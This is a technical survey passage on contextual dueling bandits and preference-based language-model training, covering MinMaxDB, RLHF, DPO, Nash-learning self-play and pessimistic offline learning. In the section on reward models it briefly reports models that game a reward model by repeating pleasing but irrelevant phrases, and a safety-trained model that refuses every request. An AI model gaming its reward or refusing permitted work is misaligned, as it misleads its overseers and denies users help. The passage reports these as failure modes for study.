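The best m is of order K^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·(ln|Π|)^(1/3), and so is the policy regret. For the decision trees and a million rounds, the regret is about 65,000, compared with 9,500 for sparring, if we leave out constants and the chance of failure in both cases.

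The method runs in polynomial time and needs far less memory than sparring, but the amount of computation in its guarantee is still far from practical. For the same example, the bounds on oracle calls are about 1.3 billion for SparringFPL and 380 million for ProjectedGD, again without constants. Each call would train a classifier on about 65,000 examples.

Random exploration has a practical advantage that the regret bounds do not measure. Dudík and colleagues point out that many large companies lack the infrastructure to update their exploration strategy after every few results. Such a company could collect random duels for a month and analyse them afterwards. But unlike sparring, random exploration requires the contexts and preference matrices to be independent draws from one distribution.

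### Predicting the preference matrix

Saha and Krishnamurthy obtain a √T rate with an efficient algorithm, MinMaxDB, by predicting preferences instead of searching through policies. They assume realizability, which here means that a known class F contains the function that maps each context to its average preference matrix. The preferences in a matrix may be cyclic.

The algorithm relies on an online regression oracle. Before each duel, this routine predicts the outcome from the context and the two actions, and afterwards it learns from the result. Reg denotes the most by which its total squared error can exceed that of the best function in F. Each round has four steps:

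1. After seeing the context, the learner collects the oracle's predictions for all pairs of actions in a matrix Y.
2. It finds sampling probabilities w that satisfy, for every action i,

   Σ_b Y(i,b)·w(b) + 2/(γ·w(i)) ≤ 5K/γ.

3. It draws both actions independently from w and holds the duel.
4. It passes the outcome to the oracle.

The sum in the second step is the predicted margin by which action i would beat the learner's mixture. The next term is large when the learner rarely draws i. The learner can therefore give an action a very small probability only if the oracle predicts that it would lose by a wide margin. The constant γ sets how heavily the learner relies on the predictions, and a larger γ means less exploration.

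For rock-paper-scissors with equal probabilities, every action has a predicted margin of zero against the mixture. The left side is 2/(γ/3) = 6/γ and the right side is 5 × 3/γ = 15/γ, so the condition holds for any positive γ.

Equal probabilities may not work when one action is better than the others. Suppose the oracle correctly predicts the entries for the election query: 0.2 for newest over most visited, 0.5 for newest over closest match, and 0.3 for most visited over closest match. With γ = 100, the limit is 0.15. An equal mixture gives 0.233 + 0.06 = 0.293 for newest, which exceeds the limit because newest would beat the mixture too often. The following probabilities satisfy the condition.

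| Action | Probability | Predicted margin over the mixture | 2/(γ·w) | Sum (limit 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.029 | 0.119 |
| Most visited | 0.2 | −0.11 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Closest match | 0.1 | −0.41 | 0.2 | −0.21 |

With γ = 1,000, the limit falls to 0.015, and the learner could draw newest 97% of the time, most visited 2% and closest match 1%. Showing newest every time would never satisfy the condition, because the other two actions would have probability zero.

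Saha and Krishnamurthy use the minimax theorem to prove that such probabilities always exist. Finding them is a convex problem with K unknowns, which standard software can solve quickly when K is moderate.

### From prediction error to regret

If some reply i beats the mixture, there are two possible reasons. The oracle may have predicted it, but the condition limits the predicted margin. Or the predictions for i may be wrong. In that case, the term 2/(γ·w(i)) ensures that the learner draws i often enough for the mistake to show up in the oracle's squared error. Together, these facts imply that in each round

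best-response regret ≤ (γ/4) × (expected squared prediction error) + 5K/γ.

Under realizability, the squared errors over T rounds add up to at most Reg, so the total regret is at most γ·Reg/4 + 5KT/γ. The best choice, γ = √(20KT/Reg), makes this

√(5·K·T·Reg).

If F contains a million candidate functions, Reg is at most 2·ln(1,000,000), or about 28. With three actions and a million rounds, γ is about 1,470 and the regret, including all constants, is at most about 20,400, or 0.02 per round.

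For a general finite class, the oracle that achieves this value of Reg keeps a weight for every function, so it has the same storage problem as sparring. Classes with an efficient regression method avoid this problem. If the entries of the preference matrix are linear in d features, a standard forecaster has Reg of order d·log(T/d), and the regret is of order √(d·K·T·log(T/d)). Plain gradient descent also works for linear predictions, but its regret guarantee is weaker, of order √K·T^(3/4).

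With a single context, MinMaxDB's regret is of order √(K³·T), up to logarithmic factors, which is K times larger than sparring's. MinMaxDB has to learn roughly K² separate entries of the matrix, while sparring only has to learn which actions do well against the current opponent.

For simple classes, margins of error can replace the sampling condition. Saha and Krishnamurthy adapt a method from research on Markov games, in which several players compete over many steps. The method adds a margin of error to every estimated entry, then picks a joint distribution over pairs such that neither side would gain by switching to a fixed action. The regret in each round is at most the expected margin for the chosen pair, which shrinks as duels accumulate. Total regret is of order K·√T for a single context, and d·√T if preferences are linear in d features. More complicated classes may not provide a usable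 margin for each entry.

### What realizability buys

Realizability lets the learner apply what it learns from one duel to others. Without it, accurate predictions for frequently tested pairs may give no information about the rest. Under realizability, MinMaxDB can compete with the best reply in every context while solving only a small problem in each round. Saha and Krishnamurthy add that the proof relies only on the bound on squared prediction error. The guarantee can therefore still hold when preferences change slowly, if the oracle can track the changes.

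The regression approach assumes that some function in F correctly predicts users' preferences, which may be false. If no function in F predicts how users respond to a certain kind of query, the learner may keep choosing the wrong mixture for those queries. Sparring doesn't have this weakness, because it is guaranteed only to match the best policy in Π, whatever the preferences are. However, Saha and Krishnamurthy cite experiments with ordinary contextual bandits suggesting that regression-based algorithms may work better in practice.

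### Why efficient learning is harder without realizability

Sparring reaches √T regret without realizability, and the classification-oracle methods avoid listing every policy. Dudík and colleagues did not find an algorithm that does both. Efficient algorithms for reward bandits already did both, so Saha and Krishnamurthy examined why the proofs for those algorithms do not carry over to duels.

Those proofs rely on estimating every policy's regret to within a factor of two, plus an error of order 1/√t after t rounds. With rewards, the learner can do this without adding much regret, because it tests a policy by following it, and a nearly optimal policy has little regret. With duels, a policy's regret is the margin by which its strongest opponent beats it, and that opponent may be a poor choice overall.

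Saha and Krishnamurthy show this with three actions and a single context. The table gives the preference matrix, where ε is a small positive number.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | −1 | 0 | ε |
| **c** | 0 | −ε | 0 |

Action a never loses more than half its duels, and c is nearly as good, since only b beats it, and only by ε. To estimate ε, the learner has to duel b against c. But a always beats b, so each of these duels adds ½ to the regret.

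Suppose T is 10,000 and the learner must tell whether ε is 0.01 or 0.08, so that b beats c either 50.5% or 54% of the time. Separating these values by two standard errors takes about 800 duels. With T = 1,000,000, the learner must distinguish values ten times smaller, 0.001 and 0.008, which takes about 80,000 duels and adds 40,000 to the regret. The regret from estimation thus grows in proportion to T, not √T.

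This leaves open whether efficient √T learning is possible. In this example, a sensible learner could settle on action a without finding out how good c is, and sparring has √T regret. Saha and Krishnamurthy call their result a weak form of hardness. It rules out a step that the earlier proofs shared, so a new algorithm would need a different kind of proof.

*Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) gives an algorithm for reward bandits whose regret is of order √(K·T·log|Π|), up to further logarithms, without assuming realizability. The algorithm adds carefully scaled random noise to the policies' estimated scores and uses an oracle to find the policy with the best noisy score. The proof tracks a single quantity from round to round instead of requiring an accurate regret estimate for every policy.

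This algorithm's guarantee does not cover sparring between two copies of it, because Banihashem and Hajiaghayi assume that an adversary fixes all the losses before play begins. In sparring, each copy's losses depend on the other copy's actions, which respond to earlier duels. The algorithm also needs extra samples of contexts, which a search engine could take from its query logs. The computation it requires is a greater obstacle. With the paper's parameter settings, the bound on oracle calls per round grows roughly as T³⁰, so the result mainly shows what is possible in principle.

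### Offline regression and continuous actions

MinMaxDB needs a regression routine that updates after every duel and predicts well on any sequence of contexts and pairs, even an adversarial one. This is hard to guarantee for complex models. An offline regression oracle only has to fit an existing dataset, as in ordinary model training.

For reward bandits, offline regression was already known to be enough. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020), by Simchi-Levi and Xu, gives an algorithm that achieves optimal regret under realizability with only about log T calls to an offline regression oracle, or about log log T calls if T is known in advance.

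*Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) extends this approach to duels with general preferences, including cyclic ones. As in MinMaxDB, the learner estimates a function from contexts to preference matrices, then chooses its actions by treating the estimate as a game. It does this by solving a regularised min–max problem, in which it looks for the mixture that does best against its strongest opponent, with an extra term that discourages extreme solutions. MinMaxDB's sampling condition has a similar structure, with 2/(γ·w(i)) as the extra term.

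Saha and Schapire's *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for General Contextual Dueling Bandits*, another version of the same work, gives a best-response regret of order K·√T for K actions, up to logarithms. The full bound also depends on the accuracy of the offline oracle. This rate looks worse than MinMaxDB's √(K·T·Reg), but the two are hard to compare because they account for the difficulty of the regression problem in different ways.

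The larger advance is for continuous actions, such as the numerical weights of a ranking function. MinMaxDB cannot handle these directly, because it needs a prediction for every pair of actions and its regret bound grows with the number of actions, K. For continuous actions, Saha and Schapire prove a regret bound of order √(d·T), up to logarithmic factors, which depends on a dimension d instead of K. They describe it as the first such guarantee for general contextual dueling bandits with continuous actions, and report much lower regret than existing methods in their experiments.

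These rates do not apply to every model that can be trained offline. In their conference slides, Saha and Schapire label the results for both finite and continuous actions "for special classes". The barrier that exists without realizability also remains, because their method learns preferences by regression and does not search an arbitrary policy class.

The table compares the main methods, leaving out constants and logarithms of T.

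| Method | Main assumptions | Computation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparring with Exp4.P | Finite policy class; contexts and preferences may be adversarial | Stores and updates a weight for every policy | Policy regret √(K·T·ln\|Π\|) |
| SparringFPL and ProjectedGD | Finite policy class; contexts and preferences are independent draws from one distribution | Polynomial number of calls to a classification oracle | Policy regret K^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·(ln\|Π\|)^(1/3) |
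| Margins of error | One context, or preferences linear in d features | Estimates with margins, and a small linear problem each round | Best-response regret K·√T, or d·√T if linear |
| MinMaxDB | Realizability; finite number of actions | Online regression, and a convex problem with K unknowns each round | Best-response regret √(K·T·Reg) |
| Saha and Schapire | Preferences learnable by regression; rates for special classes | Offline regression and a regularised min–max problem | Best-response regret K·√T, or √(d·T) for continuous actions |

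## How does language-model training fit this framing?

Training a language model on human preferences is close to a contextual dueling bandit problem. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the correspondence explicit.

| Contextual dueling bandit | Language-model training |
|---|---|
| Context x | A prompt, including any earlier conversation |
| Action a | A whole response, from the first word to the last |
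| Policy π | The model, which gives every possible response a probability |
| Policy class Π | Everything the network could become if its weights changed |
| Duel | An annotator's choice between two responses to one prompt |
| Preference probability p(a≻b\|x) | The chance that a random annotator prefers a to b |

The set of actions is far larger than in web search. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token responses. Algorithms that go through every action or every pair of actions are therefore impractical, so developers compare responses sampled from the model.

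Liu and colleagues distinguish between learning from live users and learning from paid annotators. With live users, as when ChatGPT occasionally shows someone two responses, both responses should be good, so regret is the natural measure. With annotators, a poor response does no harm, and the aim is to reach a good policy with few labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that language models, unlike the textbook bandit, usually learn from a fixed batch of comparisons collected beforehand.

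### From duels to a reward model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a reference policy π0. This is usually a model that developers have already trained to imitate good responses. They then proceed as follows:

1. They sample pairs of responses from π0, and annotators choose the better one in each pair.
2. They fit Bradley–Terry scores to these choices by maximum likelihood. The scoring function, or reward model, is typically a copy of π0 with an extra layer that outputs a single number.
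3. The policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The second step fits a scalar reward function to the comparisons. The policy then faces an ordinary contextual bandit in which this function, rather than the user, supplies the rewards. It can score millions of responses that no person has compared, and any errors in the fit become part of the reward. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes models that score higher by repeating pleasing but irrelevant phrases, and notes that a model trained only to maximise a safety score tends to refuse every request.

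### The penalty and the policy it produces

To limit such damage, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The objective is

J(π) = E_x[ Σ_a π(a|x)·r(x,a) − β·KL(π‖π0) ],

where KL(π‖π0) = Σ_a π(a|x)·log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The weight β sets how much score a given departure from π0 must earn. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety.

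If the policy can choose any probabilities for each prompt, the best policy has an exact formula:

1. For one prompt, combine the two parts of the objective into −β·Σ_a π(a|x)·log[π(a|x) / (π0(a|x)·exp(r(x,a)/β))].
2. The terms π0(a|x)·exp(r(x,a)/β) do not add up to 1. Let Z(x) be their sum, and define π\*(a|x) = π0(a|x)·exp(r(x,a)/β)/Z(x), which is a proper probability distribution.
3. The objective becomes β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π\*). Only the second part depends on π, and it is largest when π = π\*.

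Suppose a gardener asks how to prune roses and the model has three possible answers. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each probability by e raised to the answer's score gives 0.5, 0.3·e = 0.815 and 0.2·e² = 1.478. Dividing these by their sum, 2.793, gives new probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

| Policy | First answer | Second | Third | Average score |
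|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Optimum, β = 5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 |
| Ordinary bandit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In an ordinary bandit with known scores, the best policy would always give the third answer. Under the penalised objective with β = 1, that policy is worse than not training. Its score is 2 and its penalty is log(1/0.2) = 1.61, which leaves 0.39, while the reference policy has no penalty and gets 0.70. The optimal policy gets 1.03.

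The optimum is random because of the penalty, not because of a preference cycle as with the von Neumann winner. Once a response becomes much more common than it was under π0, the penalty cancels its advantage in score. At the optimum, r(x,a) − β·log(π\*(a|x)/π0(a|x)) equals 1.03 for all three answers, so moving probability from one to another would not improve the objective.

The formula also limits what training can achieve. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if all scores lie between 0 and 1, the optimum changes the probability of a response by a factor of at most e^(1/β) in either direction. With β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. An excellent response that π0 would give once in a million attempts can therefore reach a probability of at most about 2%, and one that π0 never gives stays at zero.

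### DPO

Rafailov and colleagues use the same formula in reverse. If every score function has a best policy, then every policy is the best one for some score function. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x,a) = β·log[π\*(a|x)/π0(a|x)] + β·log Z(x).

The last term would be a serious obstacle if anyone had to calculate it, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the scores of the winner w and the loser l. Both are responses to the same prompt, so β·log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels:

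p(w≻l|x) = σ(β·log[π\*(w|x)/π0(w|x)] − β·log[π\*(l|x)/π0(l|x)]).

In the rose example, the third answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.529 and the second's falls from 0.3 to 0.292. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.973 and −0.027, which differ by exactly 1, the original difference in score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the usual log-likelihood and adjusts the policy itself until the observed winners are as probable as possible:

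L(π) = −Σ_i log σ(β·log[π(w_i|x_i)/π0(w_i|x_i)] − β·log[π(l_i|x_i)/π0(l_i|x_i)]).

This replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with one classification problem, but DPO still assumes Bradley–Terry. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables can represent any score function up to an offset for each prompt, which duels cannot determine anyway. Comparisons between responses to two different prompts would help with trade-offs between contexts, but DPO cannot use them directly because the two values of Z would differ and so would not cancel.

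Each training step raises the probability of a winner and lowers that of a loser, weighted by σ(score of loser − score of winner), where the current policy implies both scores. At the start, both scores are zero and the weight is 0.5. Once the winner leads by 3 points, the weight is 0.05, so the pair has little influence. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

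The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it can fall even as both responses become less likely. For example, it falls if the winner's probability halves and the loser's drops by a factor of 100. The probability they lose goes to responses that no annotator has compared.

### A game without scores

Munos and colleagues drop the hidden score and treat training as a game between two policies, an approach they call Nash learning from human feedback. They fit a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. If P(π≻π′) is the chance that a response from π beats one from π′, the first player's payoff is

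P(π≻π′) − β·KL(π‖π0) + β·KL(π′‖π0).

Without the penalties, the solution would be a von Neumann winner, which may not be unique. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. It is unique because the penalty leaves exactly one best reply to each opponent. If π and ρ were both equilibrium policies, both would be best replies to ρ, since optimal strategies in games of this kind are interchangeable, so π and ρ must be identical.

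The equilibrium has the same form as before, with the score replaced by the chance of beating the policy itself:

π\*(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x)·exp(P(a≻π\*|x)/β).

Suppose response A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, and the reference policy assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For β = 1, the equilibrium probabilities are about 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23. For β = 0.1, they are 0.375, 0.277 and 0.347, and all three approach one third as β approaches zero.

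A Bradley–Terry model handles the same preferences badly. If annotators see each pair equally often, all three responses get the same score and training leaves π0 unchanged. If the pairs are sampled from π0, C gets the highest score because it beats A, the most common opponent. Training then makes C more common, so a reward model fitted to fresh samples would eventually score B highest. Munos and colleagues expect preference models to avoid this dependence on the choice of opponents, because the chance that A beats B is the same regardless of how the responses were sampled. With limited data, a preference model can still fit rare pairs poorly.

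### Training a policy against itself

Two competing language models would take twice the memory of one, and training them against each other tends to be unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one model is enough. If the two learners in the sparring method start out identical and use the same update rule, both get the same payoffs, because one player's gain is the other's loss and their positions are symmetric. The learners therefore stay identical, which makes the second copy redundant.

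In practice, the policy produces several responses to a prompt, and a preference model compares every pair. Each response's reward is the share of the others it beats. With four responses and no cycles, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The average of the policies over all rounds approaches a von Neumann winner at the rate set by the underlying learning algorithm. Swamy and colleagues tested the method on simulated movement tasks, not language models.

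An average of many past policies is awkward for a language model, because someone would have to store them all. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, avoids this. At step t it forms a mixture m_t, proportional to π_t^(1−ηβ)·π0^(ηβ), where η is the step size. It then moves towards responses that beat the mixture:

π_{t+1}(a|x) ∝ m_t(a|x)·exp(η·P(a≻m_t|x)).

The latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium. After T steps with suitable step sizes, its divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²·(T+1)), so with β = 0.1 the bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. This guarantee assumes exact updates and known preferences, so it doesn't cover a neural network that learns from samples.

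Munos and colleagues also trained models to summarise texts, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat a model trained by RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. Pure self-play won 48.9%, and a policy trained only to beat the fixed reference model won 14.8%. They caution that these results do not show which approach is better, because the reward model and the preference model were separate models that may have differed in quality. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the disadvantage of the game is that it is harder to optimise and needs careful, conservative updates.

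### Has dropping the score helped?

Three recent studies compare score-free methods with score-based ones on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses to 805 prompts against those of a fixed opponent. The win rates below are corrected for response length. The judges and opponents differ between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Before training | Score-based method | Score-free methods |
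|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 50.2% | DPO 54.4% | INPO 56.1%, MNPO 57.3% |
| Nan and colleagues, 2026 | 34.8% | XPO 47.1% | INPO 53.7%, DENPO 58.3% |
| Tsai and colleagues, 2026 | 31.7% | DPO 37.0% | DNO 45.3% |

XPO adds exploration to DPO. INPO is a self-play method that fits the policy directly to pairs of winning and losing responses. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MNPO, which trains the policy against several earlier policies at once. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DENPO, which adds exploration and a term that keeps each update close to the previous policy.

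The score-free methods won in every row, but none of these experiments tested the case those methods were designed for. The studies by Wu et al. and Nan et al. both took their training feedback from a reward model that gives each response a single number. In the third study, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda et al., 2026), GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 6. Preferences derived from such scores have no cycles, so the gains must have other causes.

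Tuning may affect how these methods rank. Nan and colleagues tried four step sizes for INPO and DENPO but report one setting for XPO. Across those step sizes, INPO's win rate ranged from 53.7% down to 30.2%, which is below the untrained model. This range is much wider than the gap between INPO and XPO, and each figure is an average of three training runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the range. The ranking also depends on the test. On Arena-Hard, another set of prompts, Wu and colleagues measured 43.9% for the self-play method SPPO, compared with 45.6% for DPO and 45.0% for the untrained model.

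Fresh data are another candidate. The practical version of DNO (direct Nash optimization) that Tsai and colleagues tested is a repeated form of DPO. In each of three rounds, the current model writes five responses to every prompt, GPT-4o scores them along with one of its own, and DPO trains on pairs whose scores differ enough. The DPO baseline learned from an older, fixed set of responses by other models. In separate runs, leaving out GPT-4o's responses or not reusing some pairs from earlier rounds lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points, about as much as DNO's whole lead over DPO.

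GPT-4o was also the final judge, so the evaluation may have favoured a model trained on GPT-4o's responses and ratings. The average response grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters, and each configuration had only one training run. The study is good evidence that repeated training on new samples can work well, but weak evidence for the game.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examine cycles more directly in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Their model predicts the log-odds that response a beats response b as a difference in scores plus a cyclic term, v_aᵀ·W·v_b. The lists of numbers v_a and v_b describe the two responses, and W is an antisymmetric matrix, so swapping the responses reverses the sign. Comparing 64 responses with an ordinary pairwise model takes 2,016 evaluations, whereas this model processes each response only once. On RewardBench 2, which tests how well such models identify better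 responses, they report a 1.23% improvement over their baselines with a small model, Gemma-2B. This gain is too small to suggest that cycles dominate the test, and part of it may come from the model's extra flexibility.

### When a response changes the next prompt

In a contextual bandit, an action has no effect on the next context, but in a conversation, each reply becomes part of it. Suppose a patient describes a symptom, the model can either guess the cause or ask a question first, and annotators who see only the first reply prefer the guess 65% of the time. Suppose also that the patient has a correct answer by the end of the conversation 50% of the time after a guess and 80% of the time after a question. If annotators comparing whole conversations prefer the one that ends with a correct answer, and choose at random when both or neither do, they prefer the conversation with the question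 65% of the time.

Suppose the reference policy chooses each of the two replies half the time, β = 1, and later turns do not change. Training on labels for first replies then raises the probability of guessing from 50% to 65%, while training on labels for whole conversations lowers it to 35%. More first-reply labels would only make the model more confident in guessing, which is the worse choice.

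Wu, Yang and colleagues describe the bandit as the single-turn case of a more general, multi-step problem, in which the context is everything said so far and annotators compare complete conversations. The optimum keeps its exponential form, but the score of a reply now includes what is likely to follow, such as how the user might respond and how well the policy would continue. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the penalised game in this way to conversations and to tools that return information midway. Munos and colleagues point to MTPO, an algorithm by Shani and others for multi-turn conversations. It also converges to the penalised equilibrium, but how fast depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any response it might produce.

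The DPO derivation is harder to apply to multi-turn conversations. After the first turn, the two conversations contain different replies, so their contexts differ and each turn has its own normalising term. The later terms would still cancel over the whole conversation if the user's next message were completely predictable, but real users' messages are not, so some of these terms generally remain.

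### Credit among tokens and steps

A 500-token response may lose a comparison because of one wrong number, but the annotator's choice does not identify the mistake. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, DPO pushes down the loser's tokens with the same weight, including those in correct sentences. If both responses begin with the same words, the effects on those words cancel. The tokens after the first difference share the same credit or blame, and only many comparisons can separate the mistake from the text around it.

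If we treat each token as an action, the next context is the old text plus that token, with no randomness. The multi-step problem then has the same best policy as the bandit over whole responses, but the choice between them affects how quickly a model learns.

An agent that searches the web or edits files is different because the results of its actions come from outside the model. An annotator can compare two complete runs, but a run with sensible decisions may lose because a website was down. Learning only from recorded runs is also risky, because one unusual step can take the agent to a situation the data never covered. If each step has a 1% chance of doing this, a 50-step run has a 39% chance of it happening at least once. Swamy and colleagues call these compounding errors, and their method reduces them by comparing runs of the current policy.

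Comparisons of whole runs can also express goals that a reward for each step cannot easily capture. In one of Swamy and colleagues' movement tasks, the preferred run collected as much reward as possible in the first three-quarters of the time while staying below a limit in the last quarter. The value of a step then depends on when it happens and what came before.

### When the annotators change

The bandit model usually assumes that preference probabilities stay the same. Suppose one group of annotators prefers a short answer 80% of the time and another prefers it 30% of the time. If the first group supplies 70% of the labels, the short answer wins 65% of duels. If that group's share falls to 30%, the short answer wins only 45%, even though neither group's preferences have changed. A preference model is no safer than a reward model here, because the overall preference probability it estimates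 has changed.

As with the hidden groups of users earlier, adding each annotator's group to the context would solve this problem. It would not help if the model changes people's tastes, for example if users come to expect long answers after seeing many of them. That would be another way for actions to influence later rounds.

### Preferences beside automatic checks

Some tasks need no annotator because a program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem or run tests on a piece of code. The program returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, which makes this an ordinary bandit problem with rewards.

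Developers have combined preference feedback with automatically checked rewards. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, first on comparisons, using DPO, and then on mathematics and precise instructions, using automatically checked rewards. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, with rule-based rewards for mathematics and code and reward models of human preferences for more general requests. In both cases, preferences covered qualities that a program cannot easily verify, such as helpfulness.

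Wu and colleagues' experiments on multiplayer training suggest why comparisons of general quality are a poor substitute for checking answers. DPO raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 81.96% to 82.03%, and INPO raised it to 82.94%. On HumanEval, a programming test, the model scored slightly lower after either method than before this training. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, the model solved none before training or after DPO or INPO, and one after the main version of MNPO. The same training raised win rates on open-ended prompts by 4 to 7 points.

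## When is a fixed set of comparisons enough, and when are new ones needed?

In offline learning, the learner has a fixed set of comparisons, all collected before training starts. In online learning, the current policy generates new responses during training and annotators compare them. Hybrid learning starts with an existing dataset and adds to it. Xiong and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose developers started with 1.5 million public comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more.

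A method that generates new responses is still offline if it scores them with a reward model fitted to the old labels. By this definition, standard RLHF with PPO is offline unless annotators compare the new policy's responses.

### Scores for responses nobody compared

Suppose annotators compared two answers to a question about roses, A and B, often enough to show that A scores 0 and B scores 1. The best answer, C, would score 2, but no comparison includes it. Its score doesn't enter the likelihood, so every value fits the data equally well. A reward model will still output a number for C, based on how much C resembles the answers in the dataset.

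If that guess is too low, training may pass over C. Guesses that are too high can do more damage. Suppose there are also 100 poor answers that nobody compared, each with a true score of −1. Suppose too that the reward model's guesses for these and for C have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest fitted score among the poor answers will then be about 4, and it will exceed C's about four times out of five. A policy that maximises the fitted score will choose that poor answer, and more duels between A and B would not help.

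Zhu and colleagues prove that extra data may never fix this. They construct a bandit with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted scores has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however large the dataset. In a simpler example, every comparison but one is between A and B, and the last is between B and an answer D that is 1 point worse than B. D has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood puts D's score as far above B's as the allowed range permits, and the policy chooses D. The expected shortfall is about 0.27 whether A and B are compared a thousand times or a million.

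### Coverage for comparisons

Coverage is how well the compared actions represent the actions a good policy would take. The learner must estimate how much better those actions are than a common reference point, which it can do by combining several comparisons.

If every action has its own score, the data can determine all the score differences when a chain of comparisons links every pair of actions, as Zhu and colleagues point out. If A has been compared only with B, and C only with D, the scores of C and D could both rise by 10 without changing the probability of any observed result.

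When two actions are compared only through a chain of other duels, the pair in the chain with the fewest duels limits the precision. For closely matched actions, n duels give a standard error of about 2/√n for the score difference. With 100 duels between A and B, 25 between B and C, and none between A and C, the standard errors are 0.2 for A against B and 0.4 for B against C. The standard error for A against C is then √(0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.45.

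With linear scores, r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a), the data must cover the right directions in feature space. As before, let z_i be the difference between the two feature vectors in duel i, and let V be the sum of z_i·z_iᵀ over all n duels. For a policy π, let u be its average feature vector minus that of the reference point. The coverage coefficient is

C(π) = √(uᵀ(V/n)⁻¹u).

A small coefficient means that many duels differ along the direction u. Suppose the answers differ by one unit of length in 90% of duels and by one cited source in the other 10%. A policy whose answers are two units longer than the reference has a coefficient of 2/√0.9 = 2.1. A policy whose answers cite two more sources than the reference has a coefficient of 2/√0.1 = 6.3, so the same precision requires nine times as much data.

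The reference point matters because duels cannot determine the offset. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). The actions differ only in the second feature, so duels between them provide no information about the first feature's weight. The first action's coefficient is infinite without a reference point, but at most 1 when measured relative to the second action. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

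### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The remedy of Zhu and colleagues is to judge every policy by the worst score that the data still allow:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set of all weights θ for which √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(V/n)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f. The radius f is of order κ·√((d + log(1/δ))/n), where d is the number of features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true weights.
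3. For every policy, find the lowest average score that any weights in the set would give it, relative to the reference point. This equals θ̂·u − f·C(π), the fitted advantage minus a penalty for poor coverage.
4. Choose the policy with the highest result.

If the duels leave some direction completely untested, the algorithm adds a small constant to the diagonal of V/n so that the inverse exists.

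The table applies this rule to a single question. Each answer has been compared only with a reference answer R, and the penalty is two standard errors. Score differences can't exceed 4 points.

| Answer | Duels won against R | Fitted advantage over R | Penalty | Worst plausible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 65 of 100 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 2.31 | −1.21 |
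| C | none | 2.00 (a guess) | – | −4 |

Maximising the fitted score selects C, even though there is no evidence about C. The pessimistic rule selects A. If A had won only 55 of its 100 duels, its worst plausible advantage would be −0.20, and the rule would keep R.

The guarantee follows from three comparisons, which hold whenever the true weights are in the confidence set:

1. The chosen policy is at least as good as its own worst plausible value.
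2. That value is at least as high as the best policy's worst plausible value, because the algorithm picked the highest.
3. The best policy's worst plausible value is at most 2f·C(π\*) below its true value. The fit may understate the policy by f·C(π\*), and the penalty subtracts the same amount again.

The shortfall in average score is therefore at most 2f·C(π\*), which is of order

κ·C(π\*)·√((d + log(1/δ))/n).

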